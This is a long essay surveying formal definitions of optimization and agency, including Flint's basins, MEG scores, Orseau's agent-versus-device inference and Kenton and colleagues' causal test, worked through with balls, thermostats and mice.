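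A one-kilogram ball that descends one metre releases 9.8 joules. At 20 °C, this multiplies the number of possible microscopic arrangements by about 2 to the power of 3.5 × 10²¹. Nearly all arrangements with the same total energy therefore have the ball at the bottom. Flint rejects the universe as an optimizing system because its target contains nearly all of its basin, and the ball and its valley should fail for the same reason. They pass only because Flint counts positions of the ball when assessing them, but arrangements of all the particles when assessing the universe.

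An unevenly heated metal bar raises the same problem. Its temperature becomes uniform over time, and uniform profiles are a tiny fraction of all the temperature profiles the bar could have. But almost all arrangements of its atoms correspond to a uniform temperature. Even the universe looks like a powerful but extremely slow optimizer when described by large-scale quantities such as temperature.

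Flint discusses a related worry, that any sealed system eventually runs down, and suggests either assuming an external power source or judging a system only up to some time limit. A time limit doesn't help here, because phase-space volume is constant at all times. Letting heat leave would help, but then the system is no longer closed, and someone has to decide which variables belong to it.

### A measure of goals that began with least action

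*Teleological Measure and agency*, an unfinished essay on the Arbital wiki, runs into a similar obstacle starting from physics. It begins with the law of least action as a case where describing a system in terms of optimization is more elegant than describing it as many interacting particles. It then tries to define the goals of any process by where the universe tends to go when that process exists.

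The proposal treats the universe as a computation that moves from state to state by a fixed rule f. One assigns a starting weight Π to each possible state, keeps only the states in which the process of interest exists, and applies the rule over and over. A state's score is the total weight that arrives there, with later arrivals discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 (here not the friction rate):

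U(S) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ Π(S′), where the inner sum covers every S′ that f carries to S in t steps.

States that attract many others should score highly, and the essay interprets them as goals.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have equal starting weights and γ = 0.9. If A and C both lead to B, and B leads to itself, B scores 9.33 while A and C score 0.33 each. If the rule is a reversible cycle from A to B to C and back to A, every state scores 3.33. Reversible rules never merge two states, so when the starting weights are equal, weight can't accumulate in any state. Arbital calls such measures "dull" and notes that the real laws of physics are probably reversible. With unequal starting weights the scores would differ, but only because the rule moves the initial differences from state to state.

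The essay's remedy, borrowed from the physics of entropy, is to group similar states together. The grouped system then moves at random between groups, and the probability of moving from one group to another is the fraction of the first group's states that lead to the second. This breaks the tie. But if the underlying rule is reversible and the grouped system mixes thoroughly, its long-run probability of being in a group is proportional to the number of states in that group. The apparent goal would then be the largest group, which depends on how someone drew the groups.

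### Moving up an ordering

Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) drops the requirement of a basin and applies Yudkowsky's measure to change over time. The states of a system have an ordering, which need not be anyone's preference, and optimization occurs when the system moves up it. Altair calculates each state's "absolute optimization" with the same log₂(1/P) as Yudkowsky's measure, but P is now a probability under some prior expectation. The optimization between two moments is the later state's absolute optimization minus the earlier state's.

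If the outcomes of three coin flips are ordered by number of heads, three heads has 3 bits. Two heads has 1 bit, because half of the eight equally likely sequences have at least two heads, and one head has only 0.19 bits. Going from one head to three therefore takes 2.8 bits.

The prior matters as much as the ordering. Altair imagines space probes landing on a planet covered by fog. Wherever they land, they end up in clusters because they roll to the bottoms of craters. The clustering is surprising only under a prior that doesn't account for the craters. Someone who knew the terrain would have expected it, and would attribute little or no optimization to the craters.

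Altair's research group, Dovetail, calls a system "optimizing" if its trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. *Order-theoretic optimization* counts a ball rolling down a hill as an example, but cautions that the ball has no feelings about it. Dovetail's condition is much easier to satisfy than Flint's. If states with less height rank higher, a thrown ball is optimizing on the way down, even without friction. On the way up, it is optimizing under the opposite ordering, although gravity pulls on it in the same way throughout. A satellite in an elliptical orbit alternates between the two indefinitely.

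Dovetail's *Optimization* lists robustness and retargetability as further measures for systems where one can locate an optimizer. A robustness requirement would exclude the falling ball, at least in flight. Systems with attractors would still pass, and *Defining optimization* accepts them as "boring" optimizers. When a reader suggested that a solar flare would also qualify, Altair replied that it probably would, because optimization is a weaker notion than agency and researchers should understand it first. This order is coherent, and it leaves everything worrying about AI to the definition of an agent, so calling a system an optimizer is not by itself a cause for alarm.

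As with utility functions, one can choose an ordering to fit whatever a system did. Altair considers this problem solved, but the draft takes the ordering as an input rather than deriving it from the system.

### Where the lost entropy goes

Yudkowsky had already explained why reversible laws do not forbid optimization. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows its position. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law requires at least one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, the second law would make optimization impossible if people cared equally about every variable.

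In December 2025 Daniel C, who works with Aram Ebtekar, used this to classify three ways an agent can reduce the entropy of something it acts on. One is to release heat into the environment, as the oscillator does. Another is to take a measurement and store the result, which moves the entropy into the agent's memory. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door, does this. Its memory has to record where each molecule came from, because otherwise two different pasts would lead to the same present.

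The third way uses information that the agent already has. Suppose the agent's memory holds an exact copy of 100 random bits stored in a second device. The memory and the device together have only 100 bits of entropy, because each determines the other. The agent can use its copy to set the device to all zeros. The device then loses 100 bits of entropy without any increase elsewhere, and the total remains 100 bits. However, the copy is no longer correlated with the device, so the agent cannot use it this way again.

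These sums normally depend on someone's probabilities. Algorithmic thermodynamics tries to remove this dependence. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, define the entropy of a single state x, following the computer scientist Péter Gács, as

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x).

Here x is a cell in phase space, π(x) is the cell's volume, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that identifies the cell. A state with every particle in one place has low entropy because a short program can print the repeated coordinates. Daniel C argues that an agent's capacity to optimize is therefore objective. If the demon's memory contents are compressible, the demon can free up space for more sorting, whatever an outside observer believes about those contents.

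The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. In a deliberately pessimistic estimate, Ebtekar and Hutter put the difference in length between two computers at 12 gibibytes, about 10¹¹ bits. This is negligible compared with the entropy of a gas. But the oscillator's cloud lost only 8.7 bits, and a one-in-a-million result is worth 20 bits, so even a far smaller difference could exceed quantities like these.

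The other choice is how to divide phase space into cells. The theory needs a Markovian division, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current cell. This requirement rules out many arbitrary groupings, which Arbital's remedy did not do. Ebtekar and Hutter say that characterizing when a division is even approximately Markovian is still an open problem. Even a good division would not identify which cells are the target.

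### A solver with no basin

Some things that are clearly optimizers have hardly any basin. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to Flint's definition by describing a program that minimizes a function in one step. To minimize (x − 3)², for example, it can calculate the slope, 2x − 6, set this to zero and output x = 3. It doesn't start with a guess and move it toward the answer. A bit that flips during the calculation can produce a wrong result.

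One could treat the memory cell that stores the answer as the system, since it might hold any number at the start and holds 3 at the end. But then every program that overwrites a memory cell with a fixed output would be an optimizer, including one that prints the date of a battle.

Flint conceded that the definition departs from ordinary usage, but said it was meant for the more mysterious class of processes that correct errors as they go. Numerical software also tends to use iterative methods, partly because direct ones can let errors grow. Limiting the definition to such processes is fair, but it affects how neural networks are classified. Flint counts a network that recognizes faces in a single pass as an AI system but not an optimizing one. AlphaGo's policy network also chooses each move in a single pass. It has no basin on its own, but the system formed by the network, a Go board and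 a weaker opponent moves from a wide range of positions to a win for the network.

### Who chooses the variables and the target

Flint's definition doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin a target has to be, so a target that omitted one state out of a trillion would count. Any stricter threshold needs a way to compare sizes, and the comparison depends on the variables used to describe the system. Even the bottle cap meets the definition if we track its shape instead of the water, since it springs back after a light squeeze.

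A measure that uses a baseline also requires choosing that baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several measures using a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent the result of doing nothing or taking some default action. J. Bostock's measure takes its baseline from the system itself. It compares how strongly an early disturbance affects a later state when a given component responds with how strongly it does so when that component's output stays fixed. For the heated room, 37% of a temperature disturbance remains after an hour if the controller responds, and 90% remains if the heater's output stays fixed. The logarithm of the ratio gives the controller a score of 1.3 bits. A controller connected backwards scores −1.3 bits because it amplifies the disturbance.

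This clearly defines the thermostat's contribution, but the result for the tank depends on what is treated as the component. Holding the lake's temperature fixed changes nothing because it was already constant, so the lake's contribution is zero. Holding the flow of heat through the lake side fixed gives 1.3 bits, the same as for the controller. An engineer could disconnect a heater's sensor far more easily than fix the flow of heat through a wall. That is a reason to prefer the first choice of component, but it is not part of the formula.

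Other authors restrict the class of systems instead. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations fail to push it out of its basin. Heylighen excludes a ball in a bowl by considering only systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium. This restriction also excludes Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns move about and recover from disturbances, because Lenia has no obvious energy variable. The paper leaves open whether the geometry of a basin could by itself be a general measure.

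*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, because any score only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong if it means that such scores cannot be wrong. Once someone has specified the variables, the target and the perturbations, whether the system returns to the target is a matter of fact.

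The difficulty is greater when nobody knows what to specify. The crew of a ship under attack know to track the distance between the torpedo and the hull. A neural network has billions of internal quantities, and some combination of them may settle for reasons unrelated to any goal. During training, for example, the average size of the weights could drift into the same narrow range from many starting points. This drift would satisfy Flint's definition, but an observer would learn nothing from it about what the trained network will do.

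## Agency as the best prediction of behaviour

A quantity that settles during training does little to help predict what the trained network will do. Definitions based on prediction address behaviour directly, by counting a system as an agent to the extent that attributing a goal to it helps predict what it does. However, for any system there is some goal that fits its behaviour perfectly, which is a problem for these definitions.

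### A goal for every rock

A rock lying on a hillside, like Hubinger and colleagues' brick, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the rock does and 0 to anything else. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this kind of example to argue that a system can maximize expected utility without pursuing a goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* retells the argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground.

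Shah was responding to a common interpretation of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem for lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, does not reverse a preference when probabilities change slightly, and ranks two lotteries the same way after both are mixed with an equal share of a third. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

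This restriction depends on what counts as an outcome. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap, and end up with the original drink and less money. That is a loss if the outcomes are drinks and money. But if the outcomes are whole histories, the history that contains the circular trade can rank highest. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that expected utility applied to histories can trivially describe any behaviour.

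Attributing beliefs as well as goals allows even more explanations of the same behaviour. A mouse that always runs away from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want the cheese but believe it lies in the opposite direction. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, we cannot infer both a goal and a model of the world from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two fit it equally well.

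McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, formalised this freedom as a theorem. They treat a system as a rule that gives probabilities for its next output, given its past inputs and outputs. They represent its supposed beliefs and goal together as an imaginary environment, called a teleo-environment, which need not resemble the real one. This environment takes in the system's outputs and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system cannot observe. A system is optimal for the environment if no other system has a higher chance of at least one success.

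The theorem is that every deterministic system is the unique optimum for some teleo-environment, and that no randomizing system is. The proof of the first half uses the same trick as the rock's utility function, constructing an environment where any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. The second half holds because a randomizing system is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, those deterministic systems must all do equally well, so the mixture is not the unique optimum. The full proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

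McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by a special feature of their behaviour. The rock, the thrown ball and the thermostat each have a goal for which they are uniquely optimal. A mouse that reaches its cheese 80% of the time has no such goal, although it is much more plausibly an agent than the rock.

The framework does constrain how attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step and entering room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y, and it cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A brings a success in X, and action B brings one in Y. Ordinary updating would make the system 90% confident that it is in X, which suggests A. But a second success adds nothing, so A leaves the overall chance of success at 90% while B raises it to 100%. The optimal system therefore acts as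 though it were certain of being in Y. An observer who attributes beliefs to it has to assume, at every step, that it has not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering".

This rule is for revising an existing attribution, and it does not distinguish natural attributions from contrived ones. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation. They consider it a strength that several attributions can fit one system, because Dennett also treated the stance as something an observer chooses.

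In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also require a system's internal states to behave like beliefs about hidden features of the world, and its outputs to be optimal given those beliefs. This is stricter, but it may not be strict enough. McGregor and colleagues report that earlier work on the belief requirement found that a system can be interpreted as having such beliefs under fairly weak conditions, and that the interpretation is not unique.

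### Making a goal pay for itself

The usual reply is that a goal should count only if it predicts well for its complexity. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* develops this reply with a robot that only twitches. One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and pick the twitches that maximize a utility function constructed to fit the robot's behaviour. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the goal adds nothing. By contrast, most people can predict a chess program's moves better by thinking about how to win than by working through its source code by hand.

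Descriptions can be compared by their length or by the effort of using them. Effort depends on the observer. One reader objected that many people's best model of a laptop is that it wants things, but this gives them no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Length depends only on the programming language, and switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them.

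Another reader pointed out that finding the best model of a system means working out much of its behaviour first. Someone who had done that could check directly whether the system will deceive people. This objection is strongest if finding the model requires a complete record of the system's behaviour. Often, a short record may be enough to attribute a goal to the system, and we can then use that goal to predict the rest.

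Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A "device" description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. They average over many descriptions of each kind and give the two kinds equal odds at the start. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

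where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. These combine into 24 possible situations, which allow about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some unknown rate of error. The results below are negative log likelihoods, meaning the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the moves. Lower values mean better predictions, and each difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

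| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching a distant balloon by an indirect route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

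The odds are more than 200 million to 1 against the circling triangle being an agent. They are about 940 to 1 in favour for the triangle that goes straight to a balloon. The triangle that takes an indirect route used 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the odds that it is an agent are higher still, at about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that its balloon is hard to reach, which outweighs the detours.

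The method has no category for things that are neither agents nor devices, so it gives the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device. Treating all four directions as equally likely would fit better than either kind of description, with a negative log likelihood of 138.6.

The classifications also depend on which goals and rules the observer allows. The change of balloon counts as agency only because Orseau and colleagues used a version that lets an agent switch goals. Without switching, the agent score is 92.14 and the behaviour is classified as a device's. They concede that someone might describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but this was not one of the four goals they allowed.

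### The thermostat and the falling stone

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case between a device and an agent, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of its behaviour.

Their gridworld formulas give a less balanced result for a thermostat. Suppose it reads "cold" 50 times and "warm" 50 times and always responds correctly. The device model has to learn the response to each reading separately, so it assigns the record a probability of (1/51)². An agent model with the single goal of staying near the set temperature assigns it 1/101, which puts the agent description ahead by about 26 to 1. A ball that creeps to the bottom of a valley gets the same odds if the observer records only which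 side of the bottom it is on and which way it rolls.

This advantage comes from a poor choice of devices. If the device model instead contains four ready-made rules (heat when cold, heat when warm, always heat, never heat) with one shared error rate, the odds for an agent fall to 2 to 1 and stay there however long the record becomes. The odds are 2 to 1 rather than 4 to 1 because "heat when warm" also fits, with an error rate of 100%.

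One could avoid choosing among rules by including every computable one and giving shorter programs more weight. Orseau and colleagues consider this, but some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so a device description is never much longer than the matching agent description. This limits how strongly any evidence can favour an agent. They suggest also penalizing slow programs. But that penalty doesn't count the planning time in agent descriptions, so everything might then look like an agent. They propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. These changes are sensible, but whether a borderline system counts as an agent could depend on them.

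Their example of a clear device is a falling stone. If the stone "wants to reach the ground", we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. This is a good argument against that goal, but stationary action supplies a better goal. For a thrown stone with fixed endpoints, "make the action as small as possible" predicts the exact parabola. As computer programs, the two descriptions would be about equally short, since one needs a formula for the acceleration and the other a formula for the Lagrangian. They predict the same path for every flight, so watching more flights would not help an observer choose between them.

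To predict the path from the goal, an observer must know the landing place and time in advance. This counts against the goal, because Newton's law predicts both from the throw. The observer can avoid needing that information by solving the Euler–Lagrange equation forward in time, but then no longer compares whole paths.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random choice instead of with a mechanical description. To calculate their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), an investigator first decides which variables to treat as decisions and which utility function U to test. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, Jaynes's rule then selects the policy with the greatest entropy. This gives a range of predictions, one for each level of competence at U. MEG measures how much better than chance the best of these predictions does:

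MEG_U(π) = max E[Σ (ln q(D) − ln(1/n))].

π is the system's actual policy, q(D) is the probability that a predicted policy assigns to the option taken at decision D, and n is the number of options at that decision. The sum is over all decisions, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over predicted policies.

In the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and U is +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. Each predicted policy goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability. If the mouse really goes towards it 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and its average log probability is

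0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random choice gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese can be predicted with certainty, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but it scores zero because the hypothesis that it wants cheese does not help predict its behaviour.

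The same calculation applies to an ideal thermostat that senses "cold" or "warm" and switches a heater on or off. Let U be +1 if the room then moves towards the set temperature and −1 if it moves away. The thermostat always makes the right choice, so it scores the maximum of 0.69 per decision, or 69 over a hundred decisions. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the score drops to zero, because a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. If an electrician connects the heater backwards, the score is 0.69 per decision again, because MEG gives the same score for reliably minimizing a utility function as for reliably maximizing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

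The thermostat therefore gets the same score as the perfect mouse. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, but not whether the goal predicts it better than a simple mechanical rule would. Dennett dismissed the idea that a lectern has desires because we already knew what it would do. By that standard, the thermostat should score close to zero, since the rule "heat when cold" already predicts what it does, and the goal adds nothing.

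Any deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score for some utility function over its own actions. The mouse that always goes left, for example, scores 0.69 for the goal of moving left. Investigators can avoid this triviality problem by testing only utility functions over consequences, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

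MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 gridworld to test how the score depends on the difficulty of the goal. They took policies that were optimal for reaching a goal region and made the region larger. The score fell from 37.8 for the smallest region to 16.8 for the third-smallest, then rose slightly to 18.9 for the largest. An easy goal gives a lower score because many policies achieve it, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

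They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted each policy. These scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 because the policies still headed for the nearest part of the region, which a narrower goal described well. The search is not guaranteed to find the best function. For the smallest region, it reached only 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8.

### Scoring a ball against its own action

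MacDermott and colleagues' definition of MEG can be applied to a thrown ball, although they do not do this themselves, once someone specifies what counts as the ball's decision. In the earlier example of a one-kilogram ball in flight for two seconds, the decision can be a single choice among eleven paths of the form x(t) = a·t(T − t), with peaks evenly spaced from 0 to 9.8 metres. The utility is minus the action. The real path, which peaks at 4.9 metres, has less action than the other ten. A perfect maximizer would be certain to take it, so the ball gets the maximum score of ln 11, or about 2.4.

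With 1,001 paths over the same range, the ball would score 6.9 because the physicist had divided the options more finely. It would be no more goal-directed than before. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible values of a variable can affect the score.

Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. Two Lagrangians therefore give the same MEG if their actions differ only in sign or by the same amount for every path.

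A true path that is a saddle point of the action can score much lower than one that is a minimum. For the ideal oscillator, the true path can be compared with four others, made by adding or subtracting one or two half-waves of the same amplitude. If the calculation stops at T = 3, all four changes raise the action, so the true path is the best of the five and gets the maximum score of ln 5, or 1.61. If it stops at T = 4, the motion is the same, but one half-wave lowers the action and two raise it, so the true path is neither the best nor the worst. The most accurate of the predicted policies then gives it a probability of only 23%, compared with 20% for a random choice, and the score is 0.14.

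The ball's perfect score is trivial in the way MacDermott and colleagues warn about. The physical action is calculated from the path the ball supposedly chose, so this utility function concerns the ball's own actions. If the utility depends on where the ball lands, the score is zero, because all eleven paths end in the same hand at the same moment.

The ball's path is also a doubtful example of a decision. An engineer could rewire a thermostat to give the other output, but nobody could make a ball in free flight take one of the other ten paths between the same endpoints in the same time, because only one is possible under gravity. The definition of MEG still allows an investigator to list those paths as options.

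### Stones that crave cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, propose three counterexamples to this kind of measure. In the first, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good. In the second, a stone craves the cheese but cannot move. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and captures the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour in all three cases. Without some qualification, the definition would then make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

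They accept that the theorem about systems with no effect on their goal may already cover the stone, which would score zero. They add that in a grid without cheese, zero is also the highest score available, so every behaviour would be equally goal-directed. This is true but harmless, because every behaviour should get the same score where behaviour makes no difference, and zero is the natural one.

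They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states on the way. The answer here follows from the definition even without the theorem. If every policy has the same average utility, the maximum-entropy policy is random choice, so the score is zero. The score can be positive only if the utility function distinguishes between falling in from the left and falling in from the right.

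The stone is harder to score because the result depends on which options an observer gives it. If staying put is the only one, it scores ln 1, which is zero. If the observer lists "stay", "go left" and "go right", and assigns high utility to staying, the stone scores ln 3, or 1.1, and is like Dennett's lectern. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2025 that could help. It measures a system's abilities in controlled tests, works out the best performance possible with those abilities, and checks how much of that performance the system achieves. The stone cannot do anything, so its failure to reach the cheese is not evidence about its goals.

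A more serious problem is how to specify the goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or relief from hunger, and the same movements can fit all of these. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. They see this as an advantage, since evidence of a plan for next week should be visible tomorrow. However, it also means that we cannot tell from a high score for reaching the cheese why the mouse wants it.

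Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one grid. If they compete, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and therefore on what the other expects. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which makes goal-directedness hard to measure in practice for groups of agents. This difficulty does not show that the mice lack goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard warn against treating a failure to measure something as evidence that it is absent.

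### Reference frames

Abel and colleagues list four conditions for agency, all of which depend on an observer's choices. To decide where an agent ends, for example, an observer may have to decide whether a stick is part of the person holding it. Niels Bohr observed that the answer depends on what the person is doing. A learning program's boundary might include or exclude its random-number generator, and Abel and colleagues cite work showing that this choice can change the optimal policy.

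Deciding whether a system is the source of its own actions requires a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables the model includes. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat adapts if it only has to vary its output with the temperature, but not if it has to change its rule for responding to the temperature, because that rule is fixed.

For each condition, Abel and colleagues give at least two defensible frames that lead to different answers. This shows that an observer has to choose a frame, but their further claim that the choice is arbitrary needs more support. The goal that fits their broken thermostat merely repeats its output, whereas an observer can use a working thermostat's goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees to predict when the heater will come on in weather nobody has recorded yet. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers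 could choose frames by their predictive power, but leave developing this principle to future work. If the principle succeeds, the choice will be much less arbitrary than their argument implies.

### Whether observer-dependence is a defect

For the simplest systems, the lack of a firm verdict seems to be the right result. Descriptions of a thermostat as an agent and as a mechanism are about equally short and predict the same behaviour, so a firm verdict would reflect the definition rather than the thermostat. A change of programming language could make either description the shorter one, but that would show nothing about thermostats and would not change any prediction about the room.

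The choice of language may matter much less for larger systems. Ebtekar and Hutter's deliberately pessimistic estimate of the difference between two computers was about 10¹¹ bits. Listing the weights of a network with a trillion of them, at 16 bits each, takes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, about 160 times as many. If a short statement of a goal predicted the network nearly as well as the full list, no reasonable change of language would reverse the comparison. But a large network is not necessarily an agent, because there may be no short statement that predicts it well.

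The choice of variables is a bigger problem, and it does not lessen as systems grow. MacDermott and colleagues note that a policy may be strongly directed at a variable nobody thought to measure, which would make its score misleadingly low. They recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a given set of variables provides. A high score for a consequence the investigator named in advance is therefore informative, but a low score is not reassuring. For example, an investigator who suspects a content recommender of influencing users' preferences could miss the influence completely by measuring only clicks.

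The score also covers only the situations in which someone tested the system. If a lamp always hangs over the cheese, a mouse that follows the light and a mouse that follows the cheese both score 0.69 for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. In this example, one could simply move the lamp and see which mouse still finds the cheese.

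## Agency as adapting to changed consequences

Kenton and colleagues' test for agency is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. It is based on experiments like moving the lamp, which changes the result of following the light. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

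This test can work even when behavior is too brief for a comparison of descriptions. If a mouse chooses just once between left and right, the record is too short for any account of its goals to compress, but an experimenter can still find out whether the mouse would choose differently under other conditions.

### The mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

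0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap and left becomes the better choice. They also swap if the slip probability rises to 0.75. If both changes happen together, right is best again.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In this one, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, which sets how that variable depends on its causes:

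| Variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
| The mouse's choice | The mouse's decision rule |
| The mouse's position | The slip probability |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | The probability that the cheese is on the right |

The mechanisms also have arrows between them, and these point the opposite way. The slip probability and the cheese probability both affect the decision rule, because the mouse changes its rule when either of them changes. This doesn't require anything to travel back in time, because a change to a mechanism lasts for all of the mouse's many trials, so the mouse can learn about it. If the experimenter lifts the mouse into the left square in a single trial, the rule stays the same, because the mouse had no chance to learn about the move and adapt to it.

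Two more experiments show why the mouse adapts. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. In the second, a conveyor belt takes the mouse to the same square whatever it chooses. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding because of what its choice would bring about. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm labels a variable as a decision if its mechanism passes this kind of check, and labels the variable that the mechanism responds to for its own sake as the utility.

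These graphs can also reveal influence that a designer has overlooked. One proposal for making content recommenders safer was to reward them for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase the reward. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, any change in how people react to content will change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a recommender could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

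### Thermostats and the processes that make them

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. If the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent under their definition. The same rewiring left the thermostat's MEG score at its maximum.

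Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The trained policy generally is not, because it is frozen and no longer adapts when its actions have new effects. They see this as an insight into simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

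Including the creation process makes the definition less selective. A bottle cap and its designers together also meet it, because the designers would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. Applied this way, the definition does not distinguish a thermostat from a bottle cap, but it still excludes a rock shaped only by erosion.

AlphaGo's policy network is a harder case for the definition. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing for more territory. The definition therefore finds no agent in the network alone, even though "it wants to win" predicts its moves well under the usual rules. Pointing to the training process does little to help someone facing the network, because the network can still win, or do harm, after training has finished.

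A reader of Kenton and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The reply was that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The reply contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without going through evolution, design or training again. Humans would count as proper agents, but the definition does not yet formalize this distinction.

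### A light ray that seems to adapt

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss light, so the verdicts on it here are inferences from their definition. Put a lamp 1 metre above a flat surface and a receiver 1 metre below it, with 1 metre between them along the surface. If the light crosses the surface at a distance x along from the lamp, its travel time is

t = [√(1 + x²) + n√(1 + (1 − x)²)]/c,

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum. The refractive index n is the factor by which the lower medium slows light, and the index of the upper medium is 1.

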